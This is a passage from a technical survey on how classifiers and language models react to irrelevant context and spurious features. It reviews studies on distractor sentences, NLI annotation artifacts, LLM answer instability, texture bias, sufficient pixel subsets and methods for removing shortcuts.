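The middle column compares people and models more fairly, because taking the worst result from several added sentences also counts people's careless mistakes. When people got a question wrong only after a sentence was added, 27.3% of their answers came from that sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang analysed closely.

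These irrelevant sentences were written to look like answers. In the photograph, the equivalent would be a statue of a dog rather than a toaster. An ordinary irrelevant sentence does less damage. In the CheckList tests, adding one changed 9.8% of the answers from a larger BERT model trained on SQuAD. That model was also newer than Jia and Liang's, so the type of sentence may not explain the whole difference.

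Training on distractors helped only against distractors of the same kind. Jia and Liang retrained one model on paragraphs with distracting sentences added, and its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2, barely above the 34.3 of a model without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

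### Label clues in the training data

Words that should not settle the label can also be present in the original data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which a classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). The hypothesis alone should rarely be enough to determine the label, since a reader cannot tell whether "the pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a premise they have not seen.

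The researchers trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, a standard dataset, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always gives the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more genres, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because many of the original pictures showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because workers added a purpose or a cause.

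To see whether stronger models used the same clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Reliance on these clues is the most likely explanation for the gap, but the hard examples may also be difficult in other ways. The score of 72.7% is still far above chance, so the model must also have used the relation between the sentences.

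Deleting the easy examples does not solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a clue for the other two labels. Some clues are also legitimate evidence, since a sentence about a dog does support a more general one about an animal. Negation is the clearest case, as "not" is a core feature when it reverses a statement but a spurious one when a classifier uses its presence alone to predict contradiction. Datasets with known clues like these are useful for checking whether attribution methods detect a shortcut.

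### Measuring changes that cancel out

Large language models now do much of the work that separate text classifiers once did, and their inputs often include long stretches of unrelated text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight of these models with meaningless text. They generated 10,000 pseudo-words of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "pufozu", and removed any that resembled common English words. They used the rest to build ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), which they placed before benchmark questions. Nonsense cannot contradict an answer or hint at one, which largely solves the problem of ensuring that the added text is irrelevant.

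The models answer with some randomness, so a single changed answer proves little. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without a context and twice with each of the ten contexts, which also makes 20. For question *i*, the change is

Δᵢ = (chance of a correct answer, averaged over the contexts) − (chance of a correct answer without context).

*Instability* is the average size of the change over all n questions, whichever way it goes:

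INS = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n.

*Worst-tail degradation* looks only at the questions that suffered most. Sort the changes from lowest to highest and take the first m, where m is 10% of n, rounded up. Then

WTD = −(Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎) / m.

Suppose the scores on a test's four questions change by +0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. The average change is zero, so the test score stays the same. Instability is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. Ten percent of four, rounded up, is one question, so worst-tail degradation is 0.5.

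Both measures record only whether an answer is correct, so they miss a switch from one wrong answer to another. Averaging over the contexts before taking the absolute value also cancels out opposite effects that two contexts have on the same question. Instability can therefore underestimate how often answers change.

Chance, by contrast, inflates measured instability. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average even under the same conditions, and taking absolute values counts all such differences as instability. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues built 1,000 mock experiments in which both the "baseline" and the "context" answers came from the runs without context. They then subtracted the average mock result from the measured instability. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering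 many subjects, the measured instability was 4.6% and the noise 2.2%, which leaves 2.4%.

The correction matters even more for worst-tail degradation, because selecting the questions with the largest drops favors those where noise inflated the drop. More than half of gpt-5.5's measured degradation of 20.6% was noise. As a check, the researchers selected the worst questions using half of the runs and measured the drop on the other half. For all eight models, this gave slightly higher figures on MMLU-Pro than subtracting the noise did, so the corrected values are probably not exaggerated.

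### Stable scores and unstable answers

The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro. Accuracy is in percent, and all other values are in percentage points. The first six models ran without step-by-step reasoning. The last two ran with as little as possible, because it cannot be turned off for them.

| Model | Accuracy without context | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
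| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Mistral-Large-3's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points overall, but by an average of 47.3 points on the tenth of the questions with the largest drops. The corresponding drop was 53.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 51.6 on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. It was only 12.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but the model answered just 5.1% of those questions correctly before irrelevant words were added, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

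gpt-5.5 was the steadiest of the models without reasoning. Its average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four tests, its instability never exceeded 4.9 and its worst-tail degradation never exceeded 12.2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability of all, 13.6 on GPQA, mostly because the nonsense *raised* its accuracy there by 8.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues did not find that the same questions were fragile for every model, whereas certain backgrounds in ImageNet-9 misled a classifier on many objects. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes on the same questions averaged 0.00. Noise cannot explain this, because the changes within one model were quite repeatable, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.87 between two halves of its runs. If the true correlation between models had been 0.30, the measured correlation would still have been at least 0.22.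 A developer therefore cannot find the questions that are fragile for one model by testing a different one.

A model's own uncertainty is a better predictor of how much irrelevant context affects its answers. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time without the context, with a correlation of 0.21 after correcting for shared noise. Uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. Other models' judgments of whether a question was ambiguous predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

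Random web pages and earlier unrelated questions also caused instability in gpt-5.4, and even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect. Reasoning reduces the effect considerably. Telling gpt-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The table therefore probably overstates the problem for people who use these models with reasoning on, although there were still large drops on some questions when gpt-5.4 reasoned at high effort.

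### How close multiple choice comes to classification

Answering a multiple-choice question resembles classification because the model must choose from a fixed list. The resemblance is closest in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on smaller open models, which measured the probability of the correct option's letter instead of collecting written answers. This is much like reading a classifier's softmax probability for "dog". It involves no random sampling, so the results needed no noise correction. Instability was still 6.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 8.4 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B. It was lower, at 3.7 and 6.7 points, for the versions of these models without the final stages of training.

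Multiple-choice questions differ from classification because option B may be a date in one question and a chemical in the next, while a classifier's labels mean the same thing for every input. Answering may also require calculation, so the model can make errors in intermediate steps that a sentiment classifier doesn't have. In one example, gpt-5.4 computed 22 / 2 + 9 as 19 and then corrected itself to 20, but with the nonsense placed before the question, it didn't correct the 19. New calculation errors accounted for 61.6% of the errors in a sample from the MMLU-Pro questions on which gpt-5.4 got much worse. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam are even less like classification because their questions are open-ended.

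### Where the wrong answers come from

When the added text is meaningful, models may use its content in their answers. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated facts before incomplete sentences that a model had to finish. Llama-3 8B completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but it answered "Japanese" when the sentence followed a statement that Honda produces the Honda Civic. The wrong answer is still a language, but it is the language of Honda's home country.

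The study combined sentences from 39 types of factual relation into 106 million prompts. Adding irrelevant context lowered Llama-3's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1% but changed 38.3% of its answers. The researchers then examined 500 answers that became likely only after the context was added. Of these, 71.0% belonged to the category the question asked for and drew on a recognisable feature of the context. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 was about as susceptible as the 8-billion-parameter version.

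Inside Llama-3, the general category ("languages") appeared in earlier layers than the specific answer. One route through the network carried information from the question and another from the context, and the stronger route usually determined the answer. In 1,000 cases where the context had determined the answer, Cheng and colleagues blocked the context's influence at two layers, which switched 465 answers back to ones based on the question. This mechanism cannot explain Zhang and colleagues' results, because pseudo-words have no country or category that could influence the answer.

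Irrelevant text can also weaken the right answer directly. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of putting various other sentences before "The capital of Germany is".

| Text placed in front | Change in the raw score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
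| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

Adding the sentence about computers lowers the right answer's raw score, as in the second explanation of the dog's 73.1% share. This alone does not mean that its probability falls, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every score falls equally. But irrelevant text also reduced accuracy on the four tasks the researchers tested.

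Part of the lost accuracy was traced to certain attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. When irrelevant text was present, these heads passed on some of its content and less information from the question. Blocking the added text from about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average and did little harm when the added text was useful. The detailed analysis covers five open models released between 2019 and 2024, so newer ones may work differently.

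A model may also mistake irrelevant text for an instruction, a problem that irrelevant objects in photographs don't pose. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) introduced a benchmark whose reference text contains harmless notes that look like commands, such as editorial comments. Larger models were often worse at ignoring these notes, by up to 30 points.

### Irrelevant text beside a picture

Zhang and colleagues could not predict whether a change would help or hurt. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a more regular pattern for vision-language models. They asked yes-or-no questions about pictures and added a random Wikipedia sentence after each question, excluding sentences that matched the picture. In one version, they introduced the sentence as possibly related to the picture.

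With that introduction, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 42.0% of its answers on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and its share of "Yes" answers fell by 41.7 points. Almost every changed answer must therefore have gone from "Yes" to "No". The two figures nearly matched on the other three benchmarks, where between 11.6% and 30.0% of the answers changed. Without the introduction, the model changed at most 4.3% of its answers on any benchmark. Telling the model that the sentence might matter caused most of the changes, so the version with the introduction tests misplaced trust as much as robustness to irrelevant text.

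To describe the shift, Wang and colleagues used the margin, which is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "No". A positive margin means "Yes". The margin with added text was roughly a straight-line function of the margin without it:

new margin ≈ a × old margin + b.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, a was 0.554 and b was −1.046 on questions about whether an object is present. Multiplying by a reduces the model's confidence in either answer, and adding b shifts it towards "No". Suppose the model gives "Yes" 80% and "No" 20%. The old margin is ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, and the new one is 0.554 × 1.39 − 1.046 ≈ −0.28, which corresponds to about 43% for "Yes", so the answer changes to "No". A "Yes" stays the answer only if its old margin was above 1.046 / 0.554 ≈ 1.89, or a probability of about 87%.

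Answers flipped where this formula predicts. They changed for 42.2% of the questions with the smallest margins and 0.1% of those with the largest. The line fits less well elsewhere, especially for Qwen2-VL-7B on MME. LLaVA's overall flip rate is also uncertain, because this analysis gives 16.5% while the paper's main results give 2.3% for the same model and benchmark.

The effect of irrelevant text on LLaVA depends heavily on the prompt. Placing the Wikipedia sentence before the question instead of after it cut the flip rate from 16.5% to 3.7%. The introduction alone, with no sentence after it, changed 13.5% of the answers. When the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", the direction reversed, and the share of positive answers rose from 44.1% to 86.6%. Irrelevant text thus pushes LLaVA towards a particular answer word, which depends on the choice offered, rather than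 towards denying things in general.

A shift of this kind can even raise a benchmark score. On AMBER, where two thirds of the correct answers are "No", adding an irrelevant sentence without the introduction raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy by 0.5 points but lowered the share of true "Yes" cases it recognised from 85.7% to 81.0%.

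## Which features hold a label in place, and how training shapes them

A classifier that still outputs "dog" after a toaster is pasted beside the animal may be using the whole dog, a small patch such as the muzzle, or the grass that the toaster did not cover. Pasting in a chair as well will not show which, because the dog and most of the grass remain visible.

### A two-by-two test

To find out, a tester has to change the dog and its surroundings separately, which takes four pictures: a dog on a lawn, a dog on a beach, an empty lawn and an empty beach. The table gives invented raw scores for "dog" under five hypotheses about the classifier. It adds a fifth picture, of a dog with its muzzle covered, because the other four cannot show whether the classifier uses the whole animal or only the muzzle.

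| What the classifier uses | Dog on lawn | Dog on beach | Empty lawn | Empty beach | Dog on beach, muzzle covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole animal | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Only the muzzle | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the grass | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| The animal, plus some help from the grass | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| The animal and the grass, but only together | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the strongest competing label always has a raw score of 5. All five classifiers then label the dog on the lawn correctly, and a toaster with a score of 5 would not change that. As in the earlier example, the beach dog and the empty lawn reveal which classifier uses only grass.

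Grass can affect a classifier's scores without changing its labels, which makes its influence harder to detect because the labels match those of a classifier that uses only the animal. In this example, grass raises the score from 7 to 9 when the dog is present and from 1 to 3 when it is absent. It adds 2 either way, so the contributions of the dog and the grass are additive. In a classifier that needs both together, the grass instead adds 8 when the dog is present and nothing when it is absent.

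Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet-9 covers most of these combinations with real pictures, but how the hole left by the object is filled can also affect the label.

### Labels that survive on 5% of the pixels

Covering the muzzle tests one guess about which part matters. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the parts automatically. They looked for *sufficient subsets*, small sets of pixels that give the original label with high confidence when everything else is masked. For a picture x, a label c and a set of pixels S, the condition is

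f_c(x_S) ≥ τ,

where x_S is the picture with all pixels outside S masked, f_c is the classifier's probability for the label, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99.

The search, called backward selection, masks each remaining pixel in turn by replacing it with the average value over all images, and records the classifier's confidence each time. It then permanently masks the pixel whose masking left confidence highest, and repeats this until no pixels are left. The subset consists of the pixels masked last, with just enough of them for confidence to reach the threshold. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a full search takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier per image.

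For pictures that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, less than 5% of the pixels (about 50) were enough on average to keep confidence that high. The researchers then kept the best 5% of pixels in every test picture and compared them with a random 5%.

| Network | Full pictures | Best 5% of pixels | Random 5% | Random 5%, after training on such pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.3% |
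| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 53.7% |

Four people who saw only the best 5% of pixels from each of 100 pictures named the right class 19.2% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and people score roughly 94% on full pictures. The networks find strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people, which Carter and colleagues call overinterpretation.

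The pixels selected in heavily masked pictures contain patterns that carry over to new pictures. When the researchers trained new networks on only these pixels, the networks reached 92.5 to 95.0% accuracy on test pictures masked in the same way. This is evidence that high confidence on masked pictures is not merely an accident caused by how much they differ from the training data.

This answer is only partly convincing. A trained network chose the pixels after seeing the whole picture, so which pixels it chose could reveal the label it had given. Randomly chosen pixels cannot reveal the label this way, and the networks trained on them were right about half the time. Even a random twentieth of a CIFAR-10 picture therefore carries a lot of information about its class, though much less than the results with selected pixels suggest.

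For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that ranks pixels by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Inception v3, a convolutional network, needed an average of 9.1% of a picture's pixels to stay at least 90% confident. Many of these pixels were outside the object. They followed the plate and table for "pizza", included bamboo for "giant panda", and were in the sky for "traffic light".

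In a sample of 1,000 pictures, the pixels sufficient to keep the label clustered along the borders, which the researchers take as a sign of heavy reliance on backgrounds. But the clustering may partly reflect the search method, because the faster search also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the slower one had found other pixels that were just as sufficient. The classifier may also use much more of the full picture than the sufficient pixels. Anchor explanations have the same limitation.

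### How many rules fit the same pictures

Other networks were much less accurate on the selected pixels. One ResNet18 classified the 5% pixel subsets selected for it with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting values, reached 25.8%, VGG16 27.5% and ResNet20 29.2%. Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 does not determine which rule a network learns, so equally accurate networks can rely on different patterns.

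Suppose that every dog in the training pictures appears with a visible muzzle, visible paws and grass, and that no other picture contains any of the three. These features can be present or absent in eight combinations, but the training pictures include only two, all present and all absent. A rule may give either label to each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules make the same predictions on the training pictures. Some use only the muzzle, some only the grass, and some require any two of the three. A picture of a dog on a beach, or of an empty lawn, helps distinguish between these rules because it shows one of the missing combinations.

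However, the poor transfer probably exaggerates how much the networks differ. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and backward selection looks for a set that one particular network responds to, so the set will reflect that network's quirks. Two networks could use much the same evidence in full pictures and still disagree about these scattered pixels.

### Texture, small patches and shape

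Scattered pixels are an extreme case, and a patch of fur is a more natural candidate for a small feature that holds the label "dog" in place. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a network that classifies images from small patches without using their arrangement. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right label was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without using how a dog's head, body and legs fit together.

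When shape and texture conflict, standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to label a picture by its texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 pictures made with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. A standard ResNet-50 labelled a cat with the skin of an elephant "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 17.2 to 42.9% for three other convolutional networks.

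Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that this design favoured texture for the networks and shape for the people. The borrowed texture also filled the background and often contained recognisable outlines. The people answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each kind of object. A model may also prefer a cue in a conflict because it stands out, even if the model doesn't depend on that cue in normal pictures.

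Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid for the overall outline and a 6-by-6 grid for smaller parts.

| Accuracy kept after removing | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
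|---|---|---|---|
| Local shape (6-by-6 shuffle) | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Overall shape (3-by-3 shuffle) | 83% | | |
| Texture | 80% | | |

On this evidence, the older network depended mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or an eye. The shuffled pictures contain many new edges where the pieces meet, which may have caused some of the errors. The researchers mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder pictures.

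The two studies disagree about texture, but both found that convolutional networks with basic training relied on small-scale features more than people did. The modern version of ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the earlier one, so its much better result must come from training. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Some other networks with modern training, including versions of EfficientNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

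### When the object changes but the label stays

If a patch of fur is enough for a classifier to label an image "dog", the rest of the animal could change without affecting the label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* showed that this insensitivity to meaningful changes, called *excessive invariance*, can be nearly total. In almost any image from ImageNet or MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), the researchers could change the content that determines the class without changing the network's hidden activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

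An attack of this kind shows that a failure exists, but not how often ordinary pictures trigger it. It also means that a network may not have recognised a dog even if adding a toaster to the picture changes neither the label nor the network's internal numbers. Those numbers might also have stayed the same if the dog had been replaced with a cat.

Tramèr and colleagues' digit experiments showed that training a classifier to resist small disturbances can worsen excessive invariance, where the classifier keeps its label even though the input has changed enough to need a different one. Jacobsen (2019) found the same in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Such training did not cure overinterpretation either. Carter and colleagues found that a network trained to resist adversarial changes could still assign a label from parts of the input that were meaningless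 on their own.

### Several parts together, or any one of several

Convolutional networks and transformers, which use attention to combine information from across the picture, seem to combine the parts of a picture into a label in different ways. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations, of which one picture can have many. These are the smallest sets of patches that, when the rest of the picture is blurred, still give the predicted label at least 90% of the probability it gets from the full picture.

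The researchers also removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted the reduced sets that kept at least half of the original probability.

| Network | Type | Minimal sets per picture | Patches per set | Reduced sets that keep half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | Convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
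| ConvNeXt-T | Newer convolutional | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | Transformer taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call Swin-T *compositional*. If it recognises a dog from the muzzle, an ear and two paws, covering one paw lowers its confidence only a little. They call most of the convolutional networks *disjunctive*. Such a network may rely on the muzzle and an ear together and lose most of its confidence if one of them is missing, but it can also recognise the dog from a different combination, such as the paws and the tail. Both kinds can keep the label "dog" when a toaster covers part of the animal.

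Larger sets have more possible reductions, which favours the transformers in the last column. But ConvNeXt-T has 18 times as many reductions as ResNet50 despite having smaller sets, so set size cannot fully explain the differences.

The researchers traced much of the difference to normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values. Batch normalisation, common in older convolutional networks, rescales each feature separately, while layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales the features together. Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the number of reductions by 78% in variants of both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. Narrowing the region each feature draws on cut the number by about 40%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that under batch normalisation a few very large values can dominate the prediction.

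They also tested whether regions that mattered to one network worked for another. On a scale where a fully blurred picture scores 0 and the original scores 1, the newer networks scored about 0.8 on each other's regions. Because these regions were much coarser than the single pixels Carter and colleagues used, the result supports the suspicion that searching pixel by pixel picks up quirks. The older convolutional networks did worse on regions selected using ConvNeXt models, apparently because they used a narrower range of features. These counts don't measure whether the patches lie on the object, so a compositional network might be combining a muzzle with a patch of lawn.

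### Why ordinary training rewards shortcuts

Ordinary training adjusts a network to lower its average error on the training pictures, a method called empirical risk minimisation. The usual measure of error for one picture is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss depends only on p, so grass in a picture of a dog lowers it as much as the dog's muzzle does if both raise p by the same amount.

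A feature that the network learns early can also keep it from learning others. Raising the raw score of the correct label lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. At p = 0.5, the rate is 0.5. Once the grass has raised the probability of "dog" to 99.3%, as in the earlier example, the rate is only 0.007, so the network gains little from learning the muzzle. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* also traces the failures it reports to this loss.

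Dogs on beaches would still produce a large loss, but the network can memorise them if there are only a few. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) created this situation with an artificial dataset called Squares. Each picture contains a small square, and the task is to say whether it is dark or bright. 98% of dark squares appear on bright backgrounds, and 98% of bright squares appear on dark backgrounds, so 16 of the 800 training pictures are exceptions.

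A ResNet-18 labelled all 800 training pictures correctly and scored 97.5% on 200 validation pictures, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. A rule based only on the background would score 98% on the validation pictures, because four of them are exceptions to it. The network had learned the background and memorised the exceptions in the training pictures, so it scored 51.1% on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of label and background, and 1.8% on the worst combination.

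The square's brightness always predicted the label perfectly, so the network did not need the background to fit the training data. Networks tend to learn the easier of two predictive features, which is known as simplicity bias. The spurious feature did less damage when it was harder to recognise. In a task where hair colour was the label and gender was the spurious feature, the average over the four groups was 72.7%.

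If the correlations in the training data determine which features a network uses, changing the data should change the features. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers in the conflict test was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures. Its accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures was only 60.2%, compared with the usual 76.1%, but a network trained on both kinds of picture and then on normal ones alone reached 76.7%.

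### Remedies that leave the correlation in place

If this account is right, a remedy will have limited effect when the shortcut still works on the training data. *Ensembling* averages the outputs of several networks. With five copies of ResNet18, Carter and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.2 to 96.1%, and accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures from 75.1 to 77.0%. The sufficient subsets also grew, since a pattern now had to produce high confidence across several networks. Ensembling five networks takes five times the training and computation, and it cannot remove a shortcut that all five share.

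*Input dropout* deletes a random fifth of the pixels, both in training and in use. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean pictures by 1.0 point but raised it on corrupted ones by 5.3. For VGG16, the changes were −2.6 and +6.3 points. Randomly missing pixels resemble some of the corruptions in the test. Subsets also grew, but that may be weak evidence about backgrounds, since a lawn with a fifth of its pixels missing is still recognizable as a lawn.

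### Swapping the backgrounds

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) introduces *AutoBackSwap*, which directly breaks the correlation between objects and backgrounds. A small network learns to separate the two from a few hundred pictures in which someone has marked which squares of a coarse grid contain the object. A second network fills the holes that the removed objects leave in the backgrounds. The method then slightly turns, moves and resizes each object, pastes it onto random backgrounds, and trains the classifier on the resulting pictures.

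The main test was Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land or a land bird on water. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, with and without those 240 pictures in training.

| Training method | With the 240 exceptions | Without them |
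|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary training with heavy general-purpose image changes | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO (gives more weight to groups with high loss) | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting (retrains the last layer on balanced groups) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| An earlier method that needs the exact outline of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

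The results in the right-hand column strongly support the account of training given above. Reweighting gives exceptions more weight, so it cannot help when there are none in the training data. AutoBackSwap creates its own exceptions, so it depends little on real ones.

Waterbirds is a favourable test for AutoBackSwap, because its makers also pasted birds onto backgrounds. On Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy by 9.7 to 38.0 points in five of six conditions and made almost no difference in the sixth. CLIP, which was not trained on these pictures, did better than AutoBackSwap in some conditions, with 90.3% against 72.5% in one, but scored only 31.5% on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model, reached 70.6% on Waterbirds when prompted to ignore the background, and much less without that instruction.

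One person marked the 287 pictures for Waterbirds in only a little over four hours. The quality of the filling matters little, as a plain patch of the average colour lowered the score by only about two points. Marking too little of the bird did serious harm, presumably because parts of the bird stayed in the "background".

Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs in the ImageNet-9 experiments, a drop that is hard to see in tests where the background often suggests the wrong label. Roder and Schweighofer also warn that their method does not address texture or other spurious features on the object itself. A classifier that recognises dogs by their collars would keep doing so, because the collar moves with the dog.

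### Correcting a network after training

Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct a network that has already learned a shortcut. These included Group DRO, deep feature reweighting, and two methods that estimate a direction in the network's internal values corresponding to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

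The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses an image generator to alter training pictures until the network changes its label. A teacher then judges whether the picture's true class has changed. If only the spurious feature has changed, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups in five of the nine test settings. The researchers supplied correct information about the spurious feature to every method except counterfactual distillation, which does not use it.

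| Task (spurious feature) | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour tissue (hospital's colour tint) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
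| Ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Counterfactual distillation came first in six of the nine settings, but its teacher gave it an advantage. The teacher, which in practice would be a human expert, was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, so the method received information that the others did not. In a second version of the tumour task, the method brought no improvement, and the researchers could not find out why.

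Reweighting did far worse here than on Waterbirds, partly because Delzer and Bender gave it only 32 pictures in most settings and took them from the original training data. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so p was close to 1 and retraining changed almost nothing. On the follicles, reweighting had 372 pictures, 18% of which the network still misclassified, and it gained ten points.

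The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. P-ClArC usually took one or two minutes of retraining. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data, though never more than two hours on these small datasets. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 passes and was very sensitive to its settings. Counterfactual distillation required the most computation because it trains an image generator and makes four altered versions of every picture.

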